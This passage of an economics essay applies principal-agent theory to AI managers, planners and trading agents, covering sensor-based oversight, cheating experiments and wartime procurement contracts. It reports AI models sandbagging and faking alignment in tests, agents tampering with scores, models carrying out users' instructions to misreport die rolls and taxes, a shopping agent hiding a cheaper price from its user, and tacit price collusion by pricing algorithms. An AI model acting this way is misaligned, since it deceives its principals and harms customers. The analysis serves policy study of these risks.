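Tomašev and colleagues are less sure that the aims conflict. They write that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda" that they would pursue against their users' instructions. They qualify this in a footnote, noting that in controlled tests some models have deliberately underperformed, reasoned about pretending to be aligned, or recognised that they were being tested. Even without a hidden agenda, they argue, AI agents can cause harm when developers specify a goal badly or when a model exploits gaps in it.

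The team experiments mostly support Tomašev and colleagues. If the coders in the sepsis task had been pursuing their own aims, appointing one of them as safety lead should not have helped much, since the lead ran on the same model. The ordering errors in the Beer Game also occurred without any clear conflict of aims. The cheating results fit Rauba and colleagues better. An agent that tampers with its score has a different aim from its principal, even if that aim is only to pass the test, and it often acts where the principal can't see.

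Even where the theory describes the problem well, its usual remedy, a bonus, may not work, because the models that Zhou and Ackerman and Su tested did not work harder for promised rewards. The closest equivalent to a bonus is the reward that developers use in training, which does change behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only measurable work may therefore apply more to an AI manager's training than to its pay. Monitoring and screening remain useful, because they can reveal bad work whatever its motive.

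The theory also doesn't predict how large the losses from AI agents will be. Robin Hanson argued that research on agency problems gives little reason to expect AI to extract catastrophic agency rents, the extra benefits that agents can gain from their position. Carlier and Davidson (2020) reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the models in this research depend heavily on their assumptions. Nearly all the models also assume a principal at least as capable as the agent. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less capable reasoner.

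According to the theory, rents should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and fall when agents compete for the work. Carlier and Davidson note that AIs are easy to copy, which could increase competition. But a ministry would need bids from different models to gain much from this, because copies of one AI would all have the same flaws.

Most of these models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. But the ministry might judge an AI manager by the counter at the factory gate without considering that the AI could alter it. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which such an oversight leads to disaster, and that this may be why economists give the problem little attention. The model would show that the ministry loses if the AI can alter the counter and the AI gains from doing so, but not whether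 the AI can alter it. The ministry would have to test the AI to find that out, preferably in the same kind of team it plans to use, since a single agent's results are a poor guide to how its copies behave together.

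## An AI planner with human managers, workers and owners

An AI could take over the ministry's job and leave people in charge of the factories. *Max* (Parson, 2020) explores this case through an imaginary AI planner, also called Max, which has unlimited computing power and can solve any planning problem. Parson makes this assumption to set aside the old dispute about whether a computer could work out a plan for a whole economy. In Max's economy, goods are still scarce, people choose what to buy, and some of them work. But Max needs facts from the factories, and the people there may not want to supply them.

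### Planning by quantity or by price

In the simplest version, Quantity Max, the AI tells each firm what it will receive and what it must deliver. Suppose the pump factory gets 3,000 kilograms of copper wire a month and must deliver 300 pumps. The plan balances, but the manager can wind each motor with 3% less wire and sell the remaining 90 kilograms. The pumps work when they leave the factory but burn out a year early. Parson expects human managers to cut quality and skim inputs in this way, and to mistreat workers or shift costs onto outsiders, wherever they can hide it from Max.

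More detailed orders would leave managers less room to cheat. But Parson asks why anyone would employ human managers with no discretion, or want to be one. Parson thinks that as long as managers have some discretion and private information, the agency problems of earlier planned economies would persist however powerful the computer was.

Price Max instead sets the price of everything firms buy and sell, and lets them keep profits. The manager now has a reason to save wire because the factory pays for it. Parson expects this to reduce many, though not all, of the agency problems if firms keep enough of what they earn. Prices can discourage waste but still leave a strong temptation to steal. Suppose wire costs 10 a kilogram and the manager receives a tenth of the factory's profit. Using 90 kilograms less adds 900 to profit and 90 to the manager's pay. Selling those 90 kilograms privately brings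 the manager 900.

Parson also wants Max to take away rents, meaning profits above a normal return, and thinks Max could observe them fairly easily. This could bring back the ratchet effect. A high profit may come from a lack of competitors or from a cheaper way of casting pumps. If Max responds to both by lowering the price of pumps, the manager has little reason to look for savings and good reason to hide any they find. Computing power doesn't solve this, because only people at the factory know how low its costs could go.

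Parson prefers a third version, Pigovian Max, named after taxes that make people pay for the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max then adds a tax or subsidy. If smoke from the foundry does 40 of harm for each pump, Max adds a tax of 40 a pump. The market supplies most of the information about costs and tastes that Price Max would have to collect. Parson warns that traders might rig the price they agree on, or look less hard for a good deal because they expect Max to change it. The tax also gives the manager a new reason to underreport smoke, since reporting only half of it saves 20 a pump.

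AIs rather than people might manage the firms. Parson treats this as a separate case only if Max can't see everything inside the firm and the firm's AI has different interests from Max. The firm's AI might pursue higher profits, status, happier workers or satisfied shareholders, or it might disagree with Max about what is good for society. It would bargain with Max on more equal terms than a human manager could. If the firm's AI shared Max's goal, Parson's main objection to Quantity Max would no longer apply, because the manager wouldn't skim the wire. Parson would still object that Quantity Max takes too much freedom from people, especially if it also told them where to work.

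### Replacing reports with sensors

Max could read the machines directly instead of relying on managers' reports. Parson thinks compulsory disclosure would work well for equipment sensors, cameras and internal accounts, but less well for anything a person has to observe and report. The hardest case is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. An experienced caster may know from the look of the iron when to pour it. Parson assumes that better sensors, rewards for accurate disclosure and penalties for lying would keep the problem manageable, but accepts that others may dispute this.

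Chinese cities automated their air-pollution monitoring on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution reported just before and just after each change. Reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, so earlier reports had understated pollution. Underreporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that the false figures had left people less well protected.

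Some of the gap may reflect poor measurement rather than deliberate lying, but either way automation gave the government and the public much better information. But air quality is a favourable case, because the monitor measures something close to what people care about. A counter at the factory gate would record 300 pumps whether or not they had seals. A sensor inside each pump that reported its hours of use in the field would be more useful to the ministry.

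In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper expect people to feed an AI planner false information at every stage, much as motorists put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. Even a manager who gets no bonus for output might do this, for example to keep more workers than the factory needs and so win local favour. The people who run the data systems could also mislead the planner. Gmeiner and Harper think such abuses would be hard to detect because the AI has to take its information as given.

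That last claim is too strong. Max could compare the pump count with the factory's electricity use, its copper deliveries and the farms' receipts, so a manager who inflated the count would have to make the other records match. Officials in Riazan did something similar with meat, but they needed many accomplices. Sensors controlled by different organisations would make such fraud even harder.

### Workers with an automated manager

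Companies that direct drivers through an app already use software to supervise them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) summarises two studies of how drivers respond. Liu and colleagues (2021) compared Uber drivers with conventional taxi drivers. Uber's app tracks drivers more closely, yet when high demand pushed up fares, Uber drivers were more likely to take detours that earned them money at the passenger's expense. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that closer monitoring by a ride-hailing platform led to more misconduct towards customers.

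The first comparison shows that tracking didn't prevent detours, but it doesn't prove that the app caused them, because Uber and taxi drivers may differ in other ways. The app records the whole route, but someone still has to judge whether a driver took a detour to raise the fare or to avoid traffic. A company that takes a share of the fare may have little reason to check.

Max would have a further difficulty with human workers, because Parson assumes that people without jobs would have an acceptable income. This weakens the threat of dismissal in Harrison's game between a principal and an agent. If someone who loses a job receives an income of *u* in every later period, obedience pays when

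δ(*w* − *u*)/(1 − δ) > *e*.

Suppose, as before, that the wage is 10 and shirking saves a worker effort worth 2. If the unemployed receive an income of 9, the minimum weight (δ) that workers must place on the next period for them not to shirk rises from one sixth to two thirds. Employers would need to pay more, offer work that people enjoy, or watch workers more closely. Workers would be better off, but the agency problem with their employers would be worse.

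### Whether people lie more to machines

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) describes an experiment in which students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results, some to a person and others to a machine. They earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported, and nobody could check the reports. Honest reports would average 50% successes, so the excess over 50% gives an estimate of how many unsuccessful tosses students reported as successful.

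| How students reported | Average successes reported | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | about 54% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Call with a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | about 62% | 23.4% |

Whether a person received the report mattered more than whether students spoke or typed. Students cheated nearly as much with the recorded voice, which was the experimenter's own, as with the form. They were almost three times as likely to report a suspicious eight, nine or ten successes to a machine as to a person. Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people care less about looking dishonest when no human is listening.

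In a second experiment, new participants did the task once and then chose between the call and the form for another round. For each extra success they reported in the first round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. An organisation could therefore offer both channels and audit the people who avoid talking to a human. This might work less well once people realised why the organisation offered the choice.

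Unlike these students, factory managers can usually get caught. Protte and Mir Djawadi added that risk. Participants saw a random number in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, but faced a possible check and a large penalty for lying. When the checking rules were clear, people cheated about as much with a machine auditor as with a human one. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine, and tended to either report honestly or claim the maximum rather than tell a small lie.

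Max should therefore explain how it checks reports. But if it publishes a list of what it inspects, a manager can cut corners on everything else. Max could instead announce that it checks one report in ten and may inspect any part of the factory's work, without revealing which report or part is next.

### Asking an AI to misreport

People may also use an AI to lie for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each roll paid as many US cents as the number reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to delegate the reports to a machine, and each group instructed it in a different way.

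| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad people feel about cheating. Writing a rule requires them to state the lie, which feels worse than turning a dial towards profit and leaving the machine to work out how to cheat.

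The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. A person who chose a setting at random would appear honest one time in seven, or 14%. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

The choice between a rule and a goal is awkward for a ministry. A loyal AI manager does better work if it knows the broad goal, because rules can't cover everything. But a factory owner who would never write "add 20 pumps to the report" might be willing to tell an AI to make sure the factory reaches its target, which could lead the AI to inflate the report.

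In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions for die rolls asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a version with taxes, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. Machines and humans differed more in how often they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

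The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The findings on safeguards may last longer. General reminders about honesty worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, placed at the end of the user's instructions. In a factory, the person who writes those instructions may be the one who wants the false report, so the ministry would need a way to add the ban itself and stop the factory from removing it.

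Human subordinates who refuse to cheat are a check on dishonest managers, as Evtiukhin tried to be in Riazan. A factory that replaced its bookkeepers with an obedient AI would lose that check. An AI aligned to the planner's goal would restore it, but one aligned to the factory's owner might not.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. They also cite a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and could often exploit those players. People may therefore behave differently when they delegate to a machine than when they deal with one.

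### Whose goal the AI serves

If aligned AI managers and machines replaced everyone in the pump factory, nobody there would skim wire, shirk or want a false report. Automated taxis that shared the passengers' goals wouldn't take detours for money. But people would still own the factory, run the ministry and vote for the government, and they would want different things from the factory.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI can have the right objective for one group, and be completely open about what it does, yet still serve that group at the expense of others. For example, an AI that ran the pump factory perfectly for its owner might fill the neighbours' houses with smoke. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case in which ride-hailing algorithms tasked with maximising profit urged drivers to move elsewhere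 so that fares would rise, which benefited the companies at the passengers' expense.

A vote doesn't always settle what the AI should do. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the factory's priorities:

- Farmers put cheap pumps first, clean air second and jobs third.
- Workers put jobs first, cheap pumps second and clean air third.
- Neighbours put clean air first, jobs second and cheap pumps third.

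Two of the three groups prefer cheap pumps to clean air, two prefer clean air to jobs, and two prefer jobs to cheap pumps. Even if the AI wants only to follow the majority, whichever priority it adopts, a majority would prefer another. If the groups vote between two priorities and then between the winner and the third, whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result.

Parson's proposal would avoid some of these cycles. Voters or legislators would set four numbers for Max: how much extra weight to give to people who are worse off, how much the future counts relative to the present, how strongly to avoid risk, and how to weigh consumption against other goods such as the environment. When people vote on a single number and each prefers values closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal beats every alternative. Cycles can return if people vote on several numbers as a package.

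Four broad numbers also make it harder to write a favour for one company into Max's goal. But Parson points out that many technical steps lie between those numbers and Max's decisions, and that plenty of people would like to influence those steps quietly. In an economy that produces 1 trillion a year, diverting a thousandth of output would be worth 1 billion. Max would remove many opportunities to profit from market power but create one worth far more than any of them, and its apparent neutrality could help hide the abuse.

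Gmeiner and Harper add that the people who direct an AI planner have reasons to distort it. Officials would set the goals, but programmers would make many choices in turning those goals into something the AI could pursue. The officials would answer for the results while relying on the programmers to explain them. Gmeiner and Harper present no evidence of how often programmers would abuse this position. Still, a minister who can't read the program would depend on its programmers much as the old ministry depended on its factory managers.

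An AI that learns from its principals could also learn their private aims. Gmeiner and Harper describe officials who adjust the AI's recommendations to suit themselves, and an AI that treats the adjustments as evidence of what they want. Suppose the AI recommends closing a loss-making foundry in the minister's home town, and officials remove the recommendation every year. After a few years the AI may stop recommending closure, and the public would no longer see that keeping the foundry open was a political choice. The AI would have become less useful to voters by learning to follow the officials' wishes.

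### Owners who can't judge their managers

Even a single owner with one clear goal has to find out whether the AI manager is pursuing it. *What fully automated firms will look like* warns that outside shareholders would know far less about the firm than the AIs running it.

Suppose a fully loyal manager would earn the owner 100 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 due to luck. Another manager spends a little of the profit on its own aims and earns 98 on average. After *n* years, the average result has a typical error of 10/√*n*, so the gap of 2 is twice that error only after 100 years. The owner of one factory would probably never notice the gap from the accounts.

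Copying makes the manager easier to judge. If copies of it run 100 factories with independent luck, one year gives the owner as much evidence as 100 years at one factory. This assumes the owner knows a loyal manager would earn 100. An owner who doesn't know this could compare two different AIs, but would need about 200 factories run by each for the same confidence. The comparison also removes the effect of luck that affects every factory equally, such as a drought that raises the demand for pumps.

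Profit is still an imperfect measure of what owners want. A manager that neglected the furnaces would compare favourably with a careful one for several years, until the furnaces failed. Owners could ask another AI to inspect the furnaces and the accounts, but they would have to judge the inspector. Carlier and Davidson found that agency theory rarely considers principals who are less capable than their agents, so it offers owners little guidance here.

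Some owners might not want an honest manager. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how various humans and machines had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whose lies benefited them, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Shareholders who plan to sell soon could also gain from an overstated profit, at the expense of whoever buys their shares.

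## Separate firms, each with its own AI

A planner often has to buy from companies that it doesn't run. If the ministry bought its pumps from a private manufacturer, the manufacturer's owner would choose the AI manager, and a manager loyal to that owner would try to get a high price. Governments dealt with human managers in this position when they bought aircraft in the Second World War. The companies knew their own costs, while officials had to rely on estimates and past accounts.

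### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the cost of production plus a profit. Suppose a pump costs 100 to make and the ministry adds 10%, so the manufacturer earns 10. If the manufacturer cuts the cost to 80, it earns only 8. A fixed price of 110 reverses the incentive, because the same saving raises its profit from 10 to 30. But if the manufacturer could make pumps for 80 all along and told the ministry 100, the ministry pays 22 more per pump than it would under cost-plus and gets no improvement in return.

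A third type of contract pays the cost plus a fixed fee. Hensel and McClung (1943) observed in *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War* that percentage contracts encourage waste and that fixed fees give no reason to reduce costs. According to Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II*, the United States banned percentage contracts, and its large contracts usually paid costs plus a fixed fee.

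Competing bids might have revealed the true costs, but war industries were already overstretched, so most governments had to negotiate with one manufacturer at a time (Streb and Vonyó 2014, *Historical Economics of Wars in the 20th Century*). The terms then depended on who had the stronger position. Streb (2009) found in *Negotiating contract types and contract clauses in the German construction industry* that early in the war, builders used the growing uncertainty to obtain cost-plus contracts or an extra payment for risk. Later, officials reopened the contracts to reduce the builders' profits.

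### Fixed prices for German aircraft

*Demystifying the German “Armament Miracle” During World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) uses the annual audits of seven companies that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. In late 1936, procurement officials complained that manufacturers were inflating their labour costs to earn more profit. The following spring, the air ministry switched to fixed prices, which it set for each batch based on the cost of earlier batches and the savings it expected. The manufacturer could keep any further savings, as long as its profit stayed below 10% of sales.

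Output per production worker grew by 17.3% in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2% in 1940 and 6% in 1941, but by less than 4% a year in 1942 and 1943. The Ju 88 bomber took an average of 100,000 hours of work to build in October 1939 and about 15,300 in August 1941. By 1943 Junkers, the company that designed it, needed about 7,000. Costs are a less reliable measure of productivity than hours, because the companies increasingly used foreign workers, prisoners of war and concentration camp prisoners, who cost them less than German workers.

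Budraß and colleagues argue that in the German aircraft industry, the important changes came before the war and the largest improvements came before Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. Historians have often credited Speer with the growth of German arms production. Three months after his appointment, the government ordered all arms manufacturers to switch to fixed prices.

The study's data can't show how much of the improvement the contracts caused. In 1938 the government also told manufacturers to concentrate on a few types of aircraft, and hours per aircraft fall fastest early in a long production run. The published version, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010), adds outsourcing to the explanation. Hours per aircraft also fell in the US as more of each type were built, although large US contracts in this period usually paid costs plus a fee. Long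 runs would therefore probably have reduced hours in Germany under either type of contract.

Some evidence suggests that incentives helped. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year, so few workers stayed long enough to become skilled. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, for example by introducing assembly lines. Junkers belonged at least partly to the state, but its directors received 20% to 50% of their pay as a share of its profits. Under fixed prices, they therefore gained from cutting costs.

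Experience since the war hasn't settled the question. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said the data he had seen showed no significant difference in results between the two types of contract, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Such comparisons are difficult because buyers tend to choose cost-plus contracts for the riskiest projects.

### Prices that follow costs down

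The German air ministry could inspect a manufacturer's accounts, but these recorded only past costs. When the ministry set the price for one series of Ju 88 wings, it apparently believed that the manufacturer, Siebel, could not cut its costs any further. Siebel then cut its labour costs by about another 25%.

Junkers faced three price cuts in two years, and each new price applied to six batches. Its profit per aircraft fell after each cut and generally rose until the next. Budraß and colleagues think it conceivable that Junkers held back improvements until just after a cut. That would be the ratchet effect between a state and a supplier, and it would explain how Junkers matched one steep cut with an equally steep fall in costs.

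Governments also took profits back afterwards. A US law of 1942 let officials recover "excessive profits" from war contracts that companies had already signed. Renegotiation, as this was called, lowered average profits before tax from 18.5% of sales to 10.8%, according to *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010). The companies lost much less than this suggests, because wartime taxes were high. Lincoln Electric, which made welding equipment, had to refund $3.25 million of its 1942 profits, but would have kept only about $600,000 of that after tax.

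These figures measure what the government recovered, not how companies responded. A company has less reason to look for savings it expects to return. Budraß and colleagues make this point about Germany, where the state cut the manufacturer Arado's profits from 13.5% of sales to 9% by adjusting prices after the fact.

Companies also couldn't rely on a signed contract. Jacob and Jennie Lichter, who ran a building firm in Cincinnati, objected that they had won their work by competitive bidding and had signed four of their nine contracts before the law existed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Lichter v. U.S.* (1948) as a use of Congress's war powers, but warned that it was "capable of gross abuse".

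An AI manager loyal to Junkers' owners would have solved their agency problem with their manager but left the air ministry's problem with the company unchanged. The AI would not have needed a share of the profits to look for savings, but it would still have had reason to delay a saving until the ministry had set the next price. It could also have moved costs between contracts. The ministry still paid for prototypes and repairs on a cost-plus basis, so a manufacturer could increase its profit by charging the overheads of bomber production to a prototype. The audits contain no clear case of this, but a capable AI might do it without leaving clear evidence.

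### Two margins on one pump

Two companies with loyal managers can also harm each other and their customers without hiding anything. The pump factory's motor shop and assembly line did this when each tried to maximise its own profit, together earning 1,200 instead of 1,600. Now suppose they are separate companies, so no single owner can stop them. As before, a motor costs 20 to make, there are no other costs, and *Q* pumps sell for 100 − *Q* each.

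If the supplier charges *w* for a motor, the assembler earns (100 − *Q* − *w*)*Q*, which is highest when *Q* is (100 − *w*)/2. The supplier's AI anticipates this and chooses *w* to maximise (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, which gives the same price of 60 a motor. The supplier then earns 800 and the assembler 400.

Economists call this loss double marginalisation, because each company adds its own profit margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result. The farms lose too. Their gain in the table is what the pumps are worth to them minus what they pay.

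| Arrangement | Pumps sold | Price | Profit of both companies | Farms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company adds a margin | 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 200 |
| One owner | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Pumps sold at cost | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

The two companies can earn the 1,600 without merging if the supplier sells motors at their cost of 20 and charges the assembler a fixed fee for the right to buy them. The assembler then earns the most by selling 40 pumps, as a single owner would. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both companies better off than they were when each added its own margin. Two AIs loyal to different companies could agree on such a deal in seconds if they both knew the costs.

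### When neither side knows the other's costs

A fixed fee works less well when the supplier doesn't know what the assembler can afford. Suppose that assembling a pump costs either nothing or 40, with equal chances, and only the assembler knows which. With motors priced at 20, the assembler can earn 1,600 before the fee in the first case and 400 in the second. It would always accept a fee of 400 but would accept 1,600 only half the time, which still brings the supplier 800 on average. The supplier's AI therefore asks for 1,600, and half the time the companies miss a deal that would have earned them 400 in total. No other set of prices and quantities would earn the supplier more.

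In this example the loss disappears if the assembler makes the offer instead, because it knows the supplier's cost. If each company's costs are private, letting the other side make the offer no longer helps. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, where the sale may or may not be worthwhile. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, no set of rules can ensure that the two trade exactly when the sale is worthwhile if both are free to walk away and nobody else contributes money.

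Suppose the assembler wants one special motor. It could cost the supplier anything from 0 to 100 to make and be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the assembler, with every amount equally likely. If they traded whenever the motor was worth more than it cost, their combined gain would average 16.7.

Under one possible rule, each company names a price in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The supplier then does well to ask for 25 plus two thirds of its cost, and the assembler to offer 8.3 plus two thirds of the motor's value. If the motor costs 40 and is worth 60, the supplier asks for 51.7 and the assembler offers 48.3, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total. They trade only when the motor is worth at least 25 more than it costs. Their combined gain averages 14.1, about 16% less than if they traded whenever the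 motor was worth more than it cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule does better in this case.

A rule that made honest reports the best choice for both sides would have to let each of them keep the entire gain from the trade. The assembler would pay only the supplier's cost of 40, the supplier would receive the full value of 60, and somebody else would have to provide the missing 20. The companies couldn't raise it through an entry fee, because a supplier whose costs were close to 100 would expect almost no gain and stay out. The ministry could pay, but its subsidy would equal the whole gain from every trade.

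Training AIs to be honest doesn't remove this loss. A supplier that asks for 51.7 hasn't lied, because an asking price isn't a statement about costs. Two AIs with a common goal would compare the supplier's cost of 40 with the buyer's value of 60 and make the motor.

### AIs that bargain harder

Loyal AIs could make bargaining worse than this. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain by sending someone with different incentives to bargain for them. The best representative is often someone less desperate for an agreement than they are. A person with exactly the right preferences is hard to find, but a company might be able to choose its AI's preferences quite freely.

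In the example with known costs, the supplier could give its AI a rule to reject any deal that leaves the supplier less than 1,000 of the 1,600. If the assembler believes that the rule is fixed, its best choice is to accept 600. But the assembler can also tell its AI to reject anything under 700. The two demands add up to 1,700, so the AIs reach no agreement, although both owners would have been better off with almost any division. Hadfield and Koh warn that such a race to the bottom is possible, but they cite no case of it.

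A company also has to know whether its AI represents its interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper never learns of the lower price. If the agent were a person, the law would treat this as a breach of the duty of loyalty.

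Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem and distinguish it from ordinary misalignment, because the agent does what the shopper asked and stays within the limit. The assembler's purchasing AI could similarly buy every motor on time and within budget, but always from its vendor's partner. The assembler could detect this by having another vendor's AI look for motors too, but it would have trouble punishing the agent, since fines don't deter software. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work less well on AI agents, because people can't interpret their decisions and the agents act so fast and at such scale. Kolt wants new technical and legal systems that make agents' activities visible and determine who is liable for them.

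### Four AI companies in a supply chain

*MANGO Arena*, a small pilot study from November 2026 by Sara Amar, put separate AI agents in charge of a supplier, a factory, a distributor and a retailer. Each agent's score depended on its own company's money and stock. The agents could post short public messages, but the rules forbade payments, discounts and other side deals between companies, as well as agreements that hurt customers. Three models each played six games of 12 periods, and in half the games a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

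Orders varied much more than customers' purchases, which is the bullwhip effect again. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's production was 13 to 179 times. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although ordering in bulk saved them no money.

Depending on the model, 59% to 72% of the agents' decisions came with a message that appeared to share information, such as the company's inventory or forecast. But the whole chain earned less than it did under two simple ordering rules in five of the six combinations of model and condition. The study doesn't report whether the messages were accurate, so it's unclear whether the agents used good information poorly or received unreliable information.

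The study's keyword search found no agent proposing a side payment. This is weak evidence about collusion, because the agents knew that side deals were against the rules and that the organisers recorded violations, and the game gave them no way to transfer money. The game also fixed every price between the companies, so it couldn't produce double margins or price-fixing.

The comparisons between models are also unreliable, because Amar used only three patterns of customer demand. When she repeated one model's games that included a fire, using the same demand, the measure of the supplier's swings rose from 8 to 134 in one game. Failed calls to the models had also counted as orders of zero in the first round, which made the swings look larger. The agents still tended to amplify demand when she repeated the games for two of the models.

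### Collusion between pricing agents

Competition between firms could reduce several of these losses, but only if their AIs actually compete. A supplier with rivals has less room to add a margin, and a ministry with several bidders depends less on any one company's account of its costs.

Two companies that sell identical pumps with a unit cost of 20 might each charge 60 and split a profit of 1,600 per period equally. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns almost 1,600 for one period, but suppose the other then cuts its price to 20 permanently, so that neither earns any further profit. Keeping the price at 60 is more profitable than undercutting when 800/(1 − δ) is greater than 1,600, where δ is the weight each company gives the next period's profit relative to this period's. This requires δ to be more than one half, which may or may not hold if the companies change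 their prices once a year. If their AIs check each other's prices every minute, δ is almost 1 and undercutting gains very little.

AI agents can reach such an outcome without anyone telling them to. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other and came to charge above-competitive prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found this for programs that learned by trial and error, and Fish and colleagues later found it for language models. Evidence also comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software in 2017.

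Researchers disagree about why the programs keep prices high. One explanation is that they don't experiment enough to learn that undercutting would be profitable, and making them explore more brings prices down. Another study found a similar problem in simulated financial trading, where programs that had bad luck after an aggressive trade learned to avoid such trades. If poor learning is the main cause, more capable agents might compete harder. But if agents keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against price cuts, more capable ones will probably be better at keeping them high.

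An AI that colludes in this way may be perfectly aligned with its owner, who earns 800 in every period instead of nothing because the farms pay higher prices. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it generally allows a company to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. Two AIs that learn to keep prices at 60 without exchanging messages may therefore break no law, even though the farms pay the same as they would to a cartel.

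### Merger, shared data and binding commitments

A merger between the supplier and the assembler would remove the double margin. If aligned AIs ran both divisions, they would also report their true costs to the joint owner, which would eliminate the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Pumps would then sell for 60 instead of 80. A planner who wanted pumps in the fields would prefer to sell them at their cost of 20, but the merged company has no reason to do that. In the example, the companies and farms together lose 1,800 before the merger compared with selling at cost, and the merger recovers 1,000 of that.

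Competition authorities would have to consider that the merged company might refuse to sell motors to rival assemblers, or charge them more. A merger between two motor suppliers would be worse, because it would remove a competitor without removing a margin. If companies kept merging to save bargaining costs, they would end up as the single AI-run firm that Dai imagined, with no rivals whose prices could be used to estimate its true costs.

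Verifiable data could help companies that stay separate. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that neither side can check the other's costs. With tamper-proof records from meters on its machines, a supplier could prove what a motor cost to make. Many suppliers would share these records voluntarily. Those with the highest costs would do so to justify their prices, and buyers would then suspect that the others had low costs. Suppliers with the next-highest costs would share theirs to avoid that suspicion, and so on. Companies that wanted to protect other secrets could let a neutral AI read both sides' records and announce only whether to trade and at what price.

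The German audits suggest a limit to this remedy. The air ministry had the accounts and still misjudged what Siebel could save, because records of past costs don't contain improvements that nobody has made yet. If the buyer uses the records to demand lower prices, the ratchet effect also returns. The price of pumps may fall when a supplier shows its costs to the assembler, but two competing suppliers that show each other their costs and planned prices can use the information to keep prices high, and competition authorities may treat the exchange itself as illegal.

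AIs might also be able to make promises that companies can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's source code before they act. Suppose the supplier and the assembler can each buy a machine that costs its owner 10 and saves the other company 15. Each gains 5 if both buy, but each would rather let the other buy alone. Each company could hand the decision to a program that buys only if the other company's program is identical. Neither gains by changing its program, because the other's program would then not buy. A ministry could similarly bind itself to keep a price fixed for six batches, so that a manufacturer could reduce its costs early without fearing an early price cut.

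This is easy with a short program and much harder with a modern AI model, which consists of billions of numbers that people can't read to learn how it will behave. The other side would also need proof that the company was running the program it had shown and wouldn't replace it later. Binding promises wouldn't overcome the problem of private costs either, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result holds even when both sides are certain to keep to the rules.

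Rival pump makers could use the same method to charge 60 for as long as their programs matched. Human cartels often collapse when a member secretly undercuts the others. A cartel of matching programs would not have that weakness, so to break it up, a competition authority would need the power to read the programs itself.
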